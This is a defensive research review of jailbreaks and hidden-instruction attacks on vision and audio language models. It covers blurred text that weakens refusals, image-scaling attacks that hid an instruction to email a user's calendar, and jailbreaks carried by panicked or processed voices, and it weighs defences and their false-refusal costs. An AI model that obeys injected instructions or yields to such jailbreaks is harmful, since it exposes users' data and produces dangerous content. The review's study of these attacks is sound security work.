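A typographic attack works as long as the model can read the words, and image formats and resizing methods are designed to keep pictures recognisable. Black letters on a white background stay black and white at any bit depth. Light JPEG compression adds faint marks around the letters but leaves their shapes intact. A purifier is unlikely to remove a sign or a caption, because ordinary photographs contain them too. The same applies to scenes that make a harmful request seem more acceptable.

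Shrinking an image can stop a typographic attack if the letters become too small, but the attacker can write larger ones. In Balakrishnan and colleagues' tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, requests written at 6 pixels almost never worked, while those at 10 pixels worked nearly as well as larger ones. Letters 40 pixels high would still be 10 pixels high after a fourfold reduction. Reducing them to 6 pixels would require shrinking the image almost sevenfold, which would make ordinary print in most documents unreadable. Shrinking images can also help some attacks succeed.

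Very faint lettering is a possible exception. Clusmann and colleagues found that faint lettering in medical images misled GPT-4o about as well as clear lettering. Rounding to 4 bits would often erase letters that differ from the background by only a few colour steps. This would make it harder to hide instructions from a doctor who checks the image, but it would not stop a user attempting a jailbreak, who has no need to hide the words.

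## When does shrinking an image make a model less safe?

Shrinking an image can disrupt pixel changes computed to attack a model, but it can also help attackers. Some models can still read a harmful request in a moderately shrunken picture but refuse it much less often than in a sharp copy. Shrinking can also reveal words that weren't visible at full size, so a model may receive instructions that the person who uploaded the picture never saw.

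### Blurry requests and refusals

Some developers convert long texts into images to reduce costs, because a page of small print can take fewer tokens as an image than as text. Lower resolutions save more. Song, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, tested how lowering the resolution affects refusals. They put each of 770 harmful requests from public test sets into a role-play story based on a published jailbreak, then turned the text into images of 9-point type at nine resolutions, from 15 to 300 dots per inch (DPI). The type is about 2 pixels high at 15 DPI, 7.5 at 60 and 37.5 at 300.

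Song and colleagues sent the images to ten models and told them to answer the questions in each image. Three language models judged whether each response was harmful, and people decided the 4.1% of cases where the judges disagreed. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, for five of the ten models.

| Input | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-VL-235B | GLM-4.5V | Intern-S1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
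| Typed text | 0.0 | 12.7 | 31.4 | 29.2 | 90.8 |
| 15 DPI | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| 30 DPI | 0.3 | 31.8 | 35.2 | 0.0 | 80.8 |
| 45 DPI | 30.1 | 31.7 | 67.4 | 15.8 | 86.7 |
| 60 DPI | 42.9 | 32.5 | 66.0 | 43.3 | 93.3 |
| 90 DPI | 36.1 | 12.7 | 66.9 | 66.7 | 94.2 |
| 120 DPI | 11.4 | 12.1 | 50.9 | 66.2 | 94.6 |
| 150 DPI | 0.1 | 4.9 | 37.1 | 65.8 | 95.0 |
| 200 DPI | 0.1 | 2.3 | 35.5 | 63.3 | 92.5 |
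| 300 DPI | 0.0 | 2.1 | 35.1 | 58.3 | 90.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the pattern most clearly. At 15 DPI, it couldn't read the text, so the attack failed. At 60 DPI, it transcribed 92% of the characters correctly and gave harmful answers to 42.9% of the requests. At 150 DPI and above, it transcribed over 99% correctly and almost never gave a harmful answer. GPT-4.1 also became much safer once the text was clear.

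Other models did not. The attack still worked on GLM-4.5V 58.3% of the time at 300 DPI, twice as often as with typed text. Intern-S1 answered nearly everything it could read, so degrading the image could barely raise the attack's success rate.

Song and colleagues mainly compare typed text with each model's worst resolution, which they picked after seeing the results. Picking the highest of nine rates exaggerates the effect a little. This hardly matters for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because its rates at 45 and 90 DPI were also at least 30%. It matters more for Intern-S1, where the whole difference is 4.2 points (90.8% to 95.0%) and some of it may be chance. The worst case is still relevant to security, because an attacker can try several resolutions and keep the one that works best. For a developer choosing a single resolution, the results at that resolution are more useful.

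Much of the danger came from the role-play story. Without it, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 gave harmful answers to 3.5% of requests in sharp images and 9.2% in degraded ones. With the story, the rate rose from about 5% to 47.1%. Qwen3-VL-235B's rate also rose without the story, from 3.1% to 11.7%. Song and colleagues correctly conclude that the weakness exists without any jailbreak template, but in these tests poor resolution mostly made an existing jailbreak more effective.

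Other studies have not found the same pattern. In the Cisco tests of text size described earlier, attack success on Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off as the letters grew, instead of falling back towards zero. *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking* (2026) reports that lower resolution made little difference to its attack as long as models could read the text. These studies used different prompts, and the role-play story may explain part of the disagreement. The models Song and colleagues tested are no longer the newest, so a developer would have to repeat the test on the model in use.

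### Does ordinary resizing reach the dangerous range?

Resizing can bring an ordinary document into the resolution range where Song and colleagues found the most harmful answers. Older Claude models receive a scanned A4 page at about 924×1307 pixels, or 112 DPI, even if the user uploaded it at 300 DPI. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attack worked 36.1% of the time at 90 DPI and 11.4% at 120 DPI. A full page may give different results, because Song and colleagues cropped each image to its text. Larger print would also stay clearer after resizing.

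Keeping images at full size would prevent this accidental loss of safety, but it wouldn't stop a deliberate jailbreak, because the user can upload a low-resolution image. Enlarging that image doesn't restore the missing detail.

Requiring a minimum resolution wouldn't be enough either. In another test, Song and colleagues blurred 300 DPI images without reducing the number of pixels. The attack success rate rose from 3.5% to 46.9% on Doubao and from 8.1% to 64.9% on Qwen3-VL. Noise, distortion and covering parts of the text also raised it, but only to between 9.5% and 17.8%. Developers sometimes use blur and noise to disrupt perturbations, so a defense against perturbations can make this attack more likely to succeed.

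The effect also appears in Chinese. On the three models tested, the success rate of requests in Chinese was 21 to 54 points higher at the most dangerous resolutions than at 300 DPI.

### The cognitive overload explanation

Song and colleagues propose that reading degraded text uses up processing that a model would otherwise use to judge whether the request is harmful. They call this cognitive overload, by analogy with a person so busy working out a pun that they miss its meaning.

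A simpler possibility is that small images give the model fewer visual tokens. Song and colleagues tested this by adding blank space around the degraded images to match the token count of the sharp ones.

| Images | Doubao tokens | Doubao success (%) | Qwen3-VL tokens | Qwen3-VL success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded | 95,071 | 47.1 | 113,538 | 67.4 |
| Degraded, with padding | 985,199 | 42.1 | 905,467 | 69.4 |
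| Sharp | 984,429 | 4.7 | 905,466 | 35.1 |

The padding barely changed the results, so the total number of tokens doesn't explain the effect. The number of tokens per letter still might, since the padding was blank and each letter covered only a few pixels. In the blur test, blurred letters at 300 DPI covered as much of the image as sharp ones, but the models refused far less often than they did with sharp letters. Poor legibility therefore seems to matter more than image size.

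Song and colleagues also studied a model using probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's hidden states. They trained one probe per layer to tell harmful from harmless requests, using 120 typed examples of each and keeping a fifth of them for testing. When applied to sharp images, the probes detected harmful requests in the early layers, but with degraded images they did so only in deeper layers. Song and colleagues think that refusals depend mainly on the early layers, so detection in deeper layers comes too late to trigger one.

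Overload could explain this, but so could slow reading alone. A model can't represent a request as harmful before it has worked out what the request says, and working that out may take more layers when the letters are blurred. The probes don't show that reading and safety compete for the same resources. They were also trained only on typed text, so they may miss signs of harm that the model represents differently for images. A stronger test would artificially restore the early harm signal and check whether refusals return.

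Another explanation is that safety training included few degraded images. Song and colleagues argue against this using a two-dimensional map of hidden states. Moderately degraded images were mixed in with sharp ones on the map, and only unreadable images formed separate groups. But such maps discard most of the information in the hidden states, so inputs that look close on the map can still differ in the directions that affect refusal.

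### Reading the text before judging it

The proposed remedy is a prompt that tells the model to transcribe the text in the image, then decide whether the transcript is harmful, and only then answer or refuse. On Qwen3-VL, this cut the attack success rate at the most dangerous resolution from about 67% to 4%. The remedy needs no retraining, but it made the models' output 102% longer on average, which would roughly double what a developer pays for output tokens and make users wait longer.

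The prompt also did no visible harm on 300 harmless, ordinary document questions. Qwen3-VL, Doubao and GPT-4.1 refused none of them, and their answers matched the correct ones more closely than before. For Qwen3-VL, the matching score rose from 0.39 to 0.55 out of 1. With zero refusals in 300, the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 1%. Harmless requests about sensitive subjects would be a better test of false refusals, because the models had little reason to refuse ordinary document questions.

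Song and colleagues describe the three steps as a product of probabilities. For an image I, a transcript T, a safety judgement S and a response R,

P(R, S, T | I) = P(T | I) × P(S | T) × P(R | S, T).

In the middle term, the safety judgement depends only on the transcript. A prompt can't guarantee this, because the model still has the image in its context when it makes the judgement. Giving only the transcript to a separate model, as captioning systems do, would guarantee it. Song and colleagues also didn't test attackers who know about the prompt and write text designed to interfere with the transcription or the judgement, so the 4% figure is for a fixed attack, and an adaptive one might do better.

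The remedy also depends on the harm being in the words. It doesn't obviously protect against a picture whose subject makes a harmless-looking request dangerous, and Song and colleagues don't present it as a general defence for images.

### How a smaller copy can show a different picture

When software shrinks an image, it calculates each new pixel from the old ones. Some resizing methods ignore most of the old pixels, which lets an attacker hide a second picture in the few they use. Signal engineers call the underlying problem aliasing. If samples are too far apart, different patterns can produce the same samples.

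When software shrinks an image to a quarter of its width and height, each 4×4 block of pixels becomes one pixel. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies one pixel from each block and ignores the other 15. If every pixel in a block is light grey, with a brightness of 200 on a scale from 0 to 255, an attacker can change only the copied pixel to 0. A person looking at the full-size image then sees light grey with a tiny dark dot, but the block becomes a black pixel in the smaller image. By doing this in selected blocks, the attacker can draw letters that appear only in the smaller copy.

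A method that averages the whole block gives a very different result:

(15 × 200 + 0) / 16 = 187.5.

The new pixel is only slightly darker than before. To make it black, the attacker would have to turn the whole block black, which a person would notice at full size.

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, demonstrated image-scaling attacks of this kind on image classifiers and web browsers. They also caused cloud image services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent to misclassify pictures, even though the companies kept their resizing methods and target sizes hidden. These attacks don't depend on how the classifier works. It correctly recognises the picture it receives, so training it to resist perturbations would not help.

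Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, worked out which resizing methods are vulnerable. If the software shrinks each side by a factor β and uses a window σ pixels wide to calculate each new pixel, the share of original pixels that affect the result is at most

r = (σ/β)²,

up to a maximum of 1. With β = 4, a window of one pixel uses 1/16 of the image, a window of two pixels uses 1/4, and a window of four pixels can use all of it. The attacker can make β larger by starting with a bigger image, so a method with a fixed window becomes less safe as uploads grow.

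At the time, the widely used libraries OpenCV and TensorFlow used a window of fixed size for several common scaling methods. Quiring and colleagues showed manipulated images to 36 people, who missed most of the pictures hidden by attacks on these two libraries when the reduction was more than fivefold. Pillow, another popular library, widened its window as the reduction grew, except in nearest-neighbour scaling. Attacks on its other methods still changed the smaller picture, but the participants always spotted the traces.

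Area scaling, which averages every pixel in a block, was safe in all three libraries. Quiring and colleagues designed attacks against it that produced the desired small picture every time, but only by visibly overwriting the large one. For developers who need a vulnerable method, the researchers suggest replacing each pixel that the method will use with the median of nearby pixels that it won't use. In tests on attacked images, this restored the classifier's original answer at least 99.6% of the time. It takes longer than simple resizing but much less time than running the classifier.

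A safer resizing method doesn't protect the model from other attacks. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, hid a computed perturbation, rather than a complete second picture, in the pixels that survive resizing. A perturbation needs much smaller changes to the image. Four of the five defences they tested, including the median filter, still left a weakness that made the attack more effective. The fifth, a filter that chooses nearby pixels at random, withstood the attack. A developer therefore has to test the resizing step together with the model, even if that step blocks hidden pictures.

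### Hidden instructions in current assistants

With a multimodal model, the hidden picture can contain an instruction. In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* on several Google products: the Gemini website, its programming interface, its command-line tool, Vertex AI Studio and Google Assistant on an Android phone. The attack also worked on Genspark, an assistant from another company.

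In the main demonstration, a user gave the command-line tool a harmless-looking picture. The tool shrank it, and the smaller copy contained an instruction to email the user's calendar data to the attacker. The model followed the instruction using Zapier, a service that connects it to other applications. The user saw no preview of the smaller image. Vertex AI Studio displayed the original picture rather than the copy the model received.

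The theft also depended on a setting that approved every Zapier action without asking the user, who could otherwise have stopped the email. Before attacking each product, Trail of Bits also had to work out how it resized images, which they did with test patterns such as checkerboards and concentric circles. The post gives no success rates, so it shows that the attack is possible on real products but not how reliable it is.

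In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) report that a related attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 84.5% of the time when software adjusted the image using the model's responses, compared with 32.1% for fixed images.

More recent work hides instructions without relying on ignored pixels. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to work words into detailed textures such as leaves or woven cloth. At full size, the texture distracts from the words. When software shrinks the image, the fine texture disappears but the larger shapes that form the words remain, so the words become easier to read.

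Zhao and colleagues made 300 such images at 512×512 pixels and tested them on four commercial models. They counted a test as a success if the model reported the hidden words in a smaller copy of the image but not in the full-size one.

| Size of the smaller copy | Reduction per side | Average success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 64×64 | 8 times | 58.75 |
| 128×128 | 4 times | 17.68 |
| 224×224 | 2.3 times | 6.85 |
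| 336×336 | 1.5 times | 5.60 |

Few current assistants would shrink an image to 64×64, so the last rows are closer to normal use. But the researchers trained their generator on images selected because they worked at 64×64, which probably explains part of the decline. An attacker who aimed for 224×224 from the start might do better at that size.

A model can also read the hidden words without obeying them. When Zhao and colleagues placed the images on web pages, an agent using Gemini 3 Flash noticed the hidden instruction 67.67% of the time but took a relevant harmful action only 4.00% of the time. With GPT-4o, the figures were 30.33% and 3.67%. In the comparison condition, the agents took harmful actions 2.33% and 1.67% of the time, respectively, so the attack added only about two percentage points.

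Area scaling, the safe choice in Quiring and colleagues' tests, barely affected this attack. In a separate test with an open Qwen model, the attack succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and 67% with area scaling. JPEG compression, blur and a median filter made no real difference either. This makes sense, because these methods remove fine detail and the attack depends on that detail disappearing.

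Comparing several sizes worked better. Zhao and colleagues' detector, ScaleGuard, checks one full-size view and nine smaller ones, and rejects an image if words appear consistently in the small views but not in the large one. It lowered the attacks' success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. Against attackers who had used the detector to improve their images, it lowered the rate from 42.5% to 15.0%. ScaleGuard rejected none of the 110 harmless images in the two tests, although that is too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 2% or 3%. Zhao and colleagues don't report how long it takes to check ten versions of every image.

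### Rejecting large images instead of shrinking them

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking images. If a developer has to shrink them, the company advises showing users exactly what the model will receive, including in command-line tools. It says that limiting what the model can do is a stronger defence than either measure, and that text in an image should never trigger a sensitive action without the user's confirmation.

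Neither the company's post nor SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* includes a response from Google. Anthropic's interface shrinks oversized images by default, but developers can now have it reject them with an error instead. Anthropic's guide doesn't present this option as a response to the attack. The interface automatically rejects oversized screenshots that developers return to Claude's tools for operating a computer or browser. The guide also advises developers to resize images before uploading them, so that their copy matches the one Claude receives and any coordinates Claude gives are correct.

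If a system rejects oversized images instead of shrinking them, the filter checks the same image that the model receives. A mismatch between versions can also mislead a person, if an app displays the original photograph but uploads a resized copy.

The upload limit also has to be close to the size the model accepts. In October 2025, Anthropic rejected images larger than 8000×8000 pixels and shrank any with a side longer than 1,568 pixels. An image just under the upload limit would shrink at least fivefold. In Quiring and colleagues' tests of vulnerable libraries, most people stopped noticing hidden pictures at about that ratio. The upload limit alone would not prevent such a reduction, though whether it is dangerous depends on the resizing method. For models that resize every image to a fixed size, a developer would have to require exactly that size or show the resized copy.

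Strict size limits are inconvenient because many phone photographs and scans are larger than the models accept. They also do little against jailbreaks, where the user already knows what the image contains. Users who hit a limit may even shrink a document until its print is barely legible, and Song and colleagues found the fewest refusals in that condition. For documents, a developer can avoid both the inconvenience and the illegible print by asking for a page in several full-resolution sections instead of one small image.

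## How is audio attacked, and which limits on the signal help?

Lowering the quality of a recording has mixed effects, as it does with images. It often disrupts computed changes to the waveform, but it doesn't change what someone says and barely changes how they say it. In some tests, it has made attacks more successful.

### Four ways to attack through sound

Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, sort attacks into four layers, according to what the attacker manipulates. As a harmless example, suppose a school's voice assistant has instructions not to reveal tomorrow's quiz answers. A student could try to get them by manipulating:

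- The words. The student asks the assistant to play a teacher reading the answers to a colleague, or slips the question in among several innocent ones. This is a text jailbreak read aloud, so it would also work if typed.
- The voice. The student asks the plain question in a whisper, in a panic or with a different accent.
- The waveform. The student speeds up the recording or adds an echo. With a copy of the model, the student could also compute a faint hiss that makes the model more likely to answer.
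- The internal representation. The student searches for vectors or sound tokens that make the model answer, then generates a sound that produces them. That sound need not resemble a question.

Limits on the signal mainly affect the waveform. They might also disrupt attacks on the internal representation if those attacks have to reach the model as sound.

### Ten models under the same attacks

Feng and colleagues tested attacks on ten open models with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, all read by a synthetic voice. Their waveform attacks used only ordinary processing, such as changes of speed and pitch, echo, noise and compression. They did not test computed changes to the waveform or attacks on the internal representation.

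They also tested two defences. VoiceShield is a small classifier that checks each recording before the model receives it. The other is a prompt that tells the model to refuse harmful requests but answer harmless ones, even on sensitive subjects. The table gives average rates across the ten models, in percent.

| Attack | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain spoken request) | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
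| Wording that presses the model to comply | 17.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| Narrative framing (role play) | 37.6 | 16.2 | 9.7 |
| Request placed among harmless ones | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.3 |
| 20 tries with varied voices | 45.8 | 44.1 | 9.8 |
| 20 tries with processed recordings | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.2 |
| Average of these six rows | 24.5 | 16.5 | 6.4 |
| False refusals of harmless requests | 17.1 | 30.7 | 46.1 |

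Varying the voice worked best, but the comparison favours it. The attacker had 20 tries with different voices and needed only one to succeed, but had a single try with role play. The "voices" also spoke ten languages, and about 86% of the recordings were not in English, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the voice from that of translation. The variety still mattered. The models were set to always choose their most likely answer, so playing one recording 20 times would have gained the attacker almost nothing.

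The averages hide large differences between models. Role play worked 86% of the time on Voxtral-Small but only 5% on Audio Flamingo 3, where processed recordings worked 62% of the time. On Qwen3-Omni, role play worked 45% of the time and processed recordings 1%. Developers therefore need to know which attacks work on their model before choosing a restriction.

VoiceShield nearly eliminated the attacks with openly forceful wording but barely affected those with varied voices. An attacker with 20 recordings needs only one that both passes the classifier and gets an answer. The defensive prompt protected the models much better on average, but it led them to refuse almost half of the harmless requests. On Fun-Audio-Chat-8B, the prompt cut the average attack success rate from 17.7% to 4.3% and raised false refusals from 14% to 26%. On Audio Flamingo 3, false refusals rose from 6% to 53%. On MOSS-Audio-4B,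 attacks with varied voices succeeded more often with the prompt (22%) than without it (12%).

Preparing and testing 20 voices took about 75 seconds per request, compared with 12 seconds for role play. Neither delay would deter a determined attacker, but limiting repeated attempts would make it harder to search for a voice that works. The limit would help much less against role play, which often works on the first try.

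These results come from synthetic speech and open models, so they don't show how often the attacks would work on a commercial voice assistant with its own filters.

### What each limit removes

Developers can process every recording before the model receives it. Four common methods are resampling, noise reduction, compression and added noise.

Resampling changes the number of measurements per second. A recording with f measurements per second can represent frequencies only up to

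f/2.

A recording made at the usual 16,000 measurements per second can hold frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. Reducing the rate to 8,000 removes everything above 4,000 Hz, and converting the recording back to 16,000 doesn't restore it. Speech remains understandable, although consonants such as "s" and "f" become harder to tell apart.

Noise reduction often uses spectral gating, which estimates the background level in each frequency band and turns down any sound that doesn't rise clearly above it. This can remove a faint perturbation during pauses, but a perturbation under loud speech may pass through with the speech.

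Codecs such as MP3 and AAC compress audio by storing less precisely the details that listeners would hardly notice. Attackers who want their changes to be inaudible tend to hide them in the same details. A neural codec such as EnCodec goes further, using one neural network to turn the sound into a compact code and another to rebuild it.

Adding noise is the simplest method. Engineers measure its strength as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels,

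SNR = 10 log₁₀(P_speech / P_noise),

where P is power. At 20 decibels, the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, and at 10 decibels only ten times. *SpeechGuard* (2024) recommends it because speech encoders tolerate random noise better than perturbations do. Researchers had already used noise to detect attacks on speech recognition. *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition* (2018) reports good results against one unmodified attack, but warns that they may not hold against more complex attacks.

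All four methods take some processing time and can make speech harder to understand. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026), which studies denial-of-service attacks on speech models, mentions both drawbacks. The delay matters more in a live conversation than for an uploaded file.

### Do computed sounds survive processing?

In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues computed a four-second noise that made Qwen2-Audio respond as if someone had said "Hey Qwen", a phrase that might wake an assistant. They tested the original file and a phone recording of it playing through a laptop speaker. The table gives the success rate, based on ten responses to each sound.

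| Processing | Original file (%) | Phone recording (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Sample rate × 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Sample rate × 0.8 | 100 | 0 |
| Sample rate × 1.2 | 100 | 0 |
| Sample rate × 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise reduction at 75% | 100 | 100 |
| Noise reduction at 100% | 70 | 0 |
| EnCodec at 24 kilobits per second | 50 | 0 |
| EnCodec at 12 or fewer kilobits per second | 0 | 0 |

EnCodec was the most effective, while noise reduction had no effect below full strength. The attack was easier to break in the phone recording than in the file, probably because the speaker, room and microphone had already distorted it. Raising the sample rate also broke the attack, which is a little odd because it discards no detail. Perhaps the sound reached the model at the wrong speed, in which case the test partly measured sensitivity to timing.

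Sadasivan and colleagues deliberately chose processing that they had not used when computing the noise, and they warn that an attacker who knew about it could prepare for it. Their experiments with loudspeakers make this plausible. Noise computed without any preparation never worked through the air. Including random time shifts and gaps in the frequency range in the computation raised success to 70%, and adding random background noise raised it to 100%. An attacker may well be able to prepare for a known codec in the same way, although Sadasivan and colleagues did not test this.

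Some attacks survive limits on the signal even when the attacker hasn't adapted to them. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) describes computed changes to harmless recordings that make three open models answer harmful requests. On Phi-4-Multimodal, the attack worked on 69.6% of 23 requests, both with and without MP3 compression. With noise at 20 decibels, it worked on 73.9%, which is one request more. The two Qwen models were more sensitive to MP3, but with AAC at the same data rate the attack still worked 65.2% and 69.6% of the time, so similar codecs can give quite different protection. Resampling to 8,000 measurements per second helped more, cutting success to between 13.0% and 43.5% across the three models.

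The type of processing also mattered in *GRM* (2026), which tested a computed jailbreak on Qwen2-Audio with 104 requests. Random noise lowered the attack's success rate only from 92.3% to 91.3%, while smoothing the signal lowered it to 56.7%. The researchers suggest that smoothing weakens small, carefully placed changes in particular frequency bands.

A developer could also try to detect attacks by comparing the model's responses to a recording and a processed copy of it, much as with JPEG copies of images. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) tested this with coarser sample values, resampling, filtering and a method that rebuilds speech from a simple model of the voice. None scored above 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of attacks from normal recordings. The attack changes the recording somewhat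 as an echo would, and the processing probably didn't remove those changes.

A detector that examined the model's attention (how strongly the model drew on each part of its input) caught 93% of these attacks, but 69% when the attacker adjusted the sound to avoid it. Such a detector also needs access to the model's internals, which a developer renting a commercial model doesn't have.

### Would cutting out frequencies help?

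If a computed attack depended on one part of the frequency range, a developer could filter out that part and leave the rest of the speech alone. In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attack on Qwen2-Audio depended on one part in this way. Their computed changes raised the success rate of 520 harmful requests from 0.8% to 76.7%. They then divided the range up to 8,000 Hz into eight bands and removed the changes from one band at a time.

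The jailbreak seems to depend on most parts of the perturbation, not just the high frequencies. Removing the top band cut the success rate to 5.4%, and removing the lowest cut it to 24%. With eight bands of equal width, removing any one of them left a success rate of 30% or less. With bands that each held an equal share of the perturbation's energy, the rate was between 7% and 16%.

That sounds promising for a filter, but the experiment didn't test one. For speech x, perturbation δ and an ordinary linear filter F,

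F(x + δ) = F(x) + F(δ).

A real filter changes the speech as well as the perturbation, but Chen, Kim and colleagues added the filtered perturbation to unfiltered speech, x + F(δ). They did not measure how well the model would understand filtered speech, and they caution that cutting a broad range of low frequencies could remove important parts of the voice.

The most appealing cut is a narrow one near the top of the frequency range, where speech has relatively little energy. Removing the attack's changes between 7,520 and 7,960 Hz lowered its success rate to 10%. The researchers did not compare this with random cuts of the same kind, so they leave open whether this band matters more than others.

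An attacker who knows about the filter can also put the changes in frequencies it doesn't remove. In a small test on 20 requests, the researchers recomputed the attack using only about half of the frequency slices, chosen at random. It worked 86% of the time on average, compared with 95% using all of them. Limiting the attack to one of two bands cut success to 0% or 25%, depending on the band, and allowing both gave 40%. The random slices were scattered over the whole range, whereas a filter usually removes one continuous block, so the 86% may overstate what an attacker could do against a real filter. Still, a filter narrow enough to preserve the speech would probably leave an adaptive attacker many frequencies to use.

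### What a filter leaves in place

A panicked voice differs from a calm one mainly in pitch, loudness and timing. These patterns last much longer than the fine details of a perturbation and occupy the same frequencies as the words, so a filter that leaves speech intelligible also leaves most of the emotion. It leaves most of an accent too, because an accent lies in the vowels, consonants and rhythm of the words.

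Qian and Li (2026), in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, measured how much delivery matters when the words stay the same. They had a speech program read 95 harmful requests in six ways and gave the recordings to Qwen2-Audio.

| Delivery | Successful requests out of 95 |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 |
| Panic | 38 |
| Anger | 35 |
| Fast | 32 |
| Commanding | 29 |
| Whisper | 28 |
| At least one of the six | 44 |

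Each delivery had one try, so the jump from 4 to 38 isn't due to extra attempts. Only the commanding version used a different speaker. Panic also worked in 25 of 60 recordings in which three coached people, rather than software, spoke the requests. GPT-4o was more resistant. At least one of the six deliveries worked on it for 15 of the 95 requests, while a neutral voice worked about 2% of the time.

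The effect persisted after Qian and Li gave all the recordings the same average loudness and resampled them to 16,000 measurements per second, so adjusting the volume isn't enough to remove it. The resampling was a weak test, because 16,000 is a normal rate for speech models and keeps nearly all the information they use.

It isn't clear why delivery has such an effect. Safety training may have included few emotional voices, or the model may treat a panicked speaker as someone who urgently needs help. The attack worked best on requests about self-harm, which supports the second explanation, but the sample was small (10 successes out of 15). If the first explanation is right, training on emotional speech might fix the problem. Transcribing the speech would remove the delivery.

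Filters have even less effect on the choice of words. *SpeechJBB* (2026) tested spoken harmful requests on nine open and commercial models. Requests in a single language succeeded 16.4% of the time on average, and mixing languages within a sentence raised this only to 17.0%. In a related test, surrounding the sensitive terms with invented words raised success from 18.4% to as much as 24.6%. Any processing that preserves normal speech will also preserve invented words.

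### When poorer sound weakens refusals

In its 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, OpenAI described "anecdotal evidence" that poor audio quality, background noise and echoes made the model's safety behaviour less reliable. It gave no rates for this effect, but the evidence suggests that degrading every recording to disrupt perturbations could also weaken refusals, as blurring did with images of text.

The ten-model experiment gives some newer evidence. Ordinary processing raised the success of plain spoken requests from 7.1% to 22.3%, and the speech stayed easy to recognise. But this figure shows what an attacker can gain by trying 20 versions, not what happens when a developer applies one. About 15 more requests out of 100 succeeded in at least one of the 19 processed versions. If each succeeded in only one version, a single version would add

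15 / 19 ≈ 0.8

successes per 100 requests, and it might also stop some that had worked without processing. A developer's fixed setting could therefore make the model slightly safer on average even though the attacker's search makes it much less safe. The experiment also combined several kinds of processing in most versions, so it can't show whether echo, noise or compression did the damage.

Tests of added noise are more direct, but their results conflict. *GRM* covers a computed attack and two attacks that edit recordings in simpler ways. Adding noise raised the success rates of the two simpler attacks on Qwen2-Audio from 48.1% to 56.7% and from 49.0% to 62.5%. The smaller increase is nine requests out of 104 and could be due to chance. *GRM* suggests that noise may mask abrupt flaws left by the editing, so the model handles the recording better.

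Qian and Li found the opposite in a pilot test on the same model. Noise at 20 decibels cut the success rate of their six deliveries from 46.3% to 14.7%. The noise may obscure some of the vocal detail that weakened refusals, even though it doesn't remove panic from a voice. It may also make the request harder to understand, in which case a confused answer would count as a successful defence. With the noise, the model refused 8.4% of 500 harmless emotional recordings. Qian and Li don't report the refusal rate without noise, so it's unclear how many of these refusals the noise caused.

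Noise has helped some attacks and hindered others on the same model, so developers can't rely on published averages. They have to test the exact setting they plan to use, including on emotional speech and edited recordings.

Cleaning up the sound can also have a drawback, because background noise sometimes carries meaning. Someone who asks "How do I kill it?" while a mosquito buzzes is probably asking about the mosquito. *AOR-Bench* (2026) measures false refusals with recordings in which the words seem harmful alone but the background shows that they are innocent. Noise reduction that removes the background would leave the model with only the harmful-sounding words.

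Interruptions are another weakness specific to live conversation, alongside sound quality. OpenAI saw GPT-4o's safety behaviour weaken when people interrupted it, intentionally or not, and filtering the recording would not prevent that.

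## Does turning images and speech into text first protect the model?

A developer can have one program describe an image or transcribe a recording, and give the language model the resulting text. This keeps manipulated pixels and waveforms away from the model only if it receives nothing but the text, and many published defences also give it the image. Attackers can also target the converter, and even an accurate converter will pass on an attacker's instruction if it is plainly written in the image or spoken in the recording.

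### Three designs

Developers can use the text in three ways:

- Text-only answering. The answering model receives the caption or transcript and never the original. Chained voice pipelines work this way.
- A text check. A filter examines the caption or transcript, but the answering model still receives the original. OpenAI did this when it ran a text classifier over GPT‑4o's transcripts.
- Caption-first answering. One model receives the image, writes a caption, and then answers with both in its context. Song and colleagues' transcribe-then-judge prompt for blurry text is a version of this.

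Converting images and speech into text keeps the original input away from the model only if the model answers from the text alone. This matters most when the converter misses something. Suppose a transcript leaves out a quiet second voice in a recording. A filter that checks only the transcript would approve it, and the model would then process the full recording, including the second voice. If the model answered from the transcript alone, it would never receive that voice's words.

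Attackers can hide harmful speech under other speech. *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Mitigation with SALMONN-Guard* (2025) reports that this got past safety training more often when the harmful speech was quieter and faster. Those changes probably also make it harder to transcribe.

### Captioning the image after a harmful answer

An early and influential method, ECSO, combines several of these ideas. Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, describe four steps:

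1. The model answers the request with the image present.
2. The same model judges whether its answer is harmful. If not, the user receives the answer.
3. If the answer is harmful, the model writes a caption of the image, with the user's request in view so that the caption covers the relevant details.
4. The model answers again from the request and the caption, without the image, under an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

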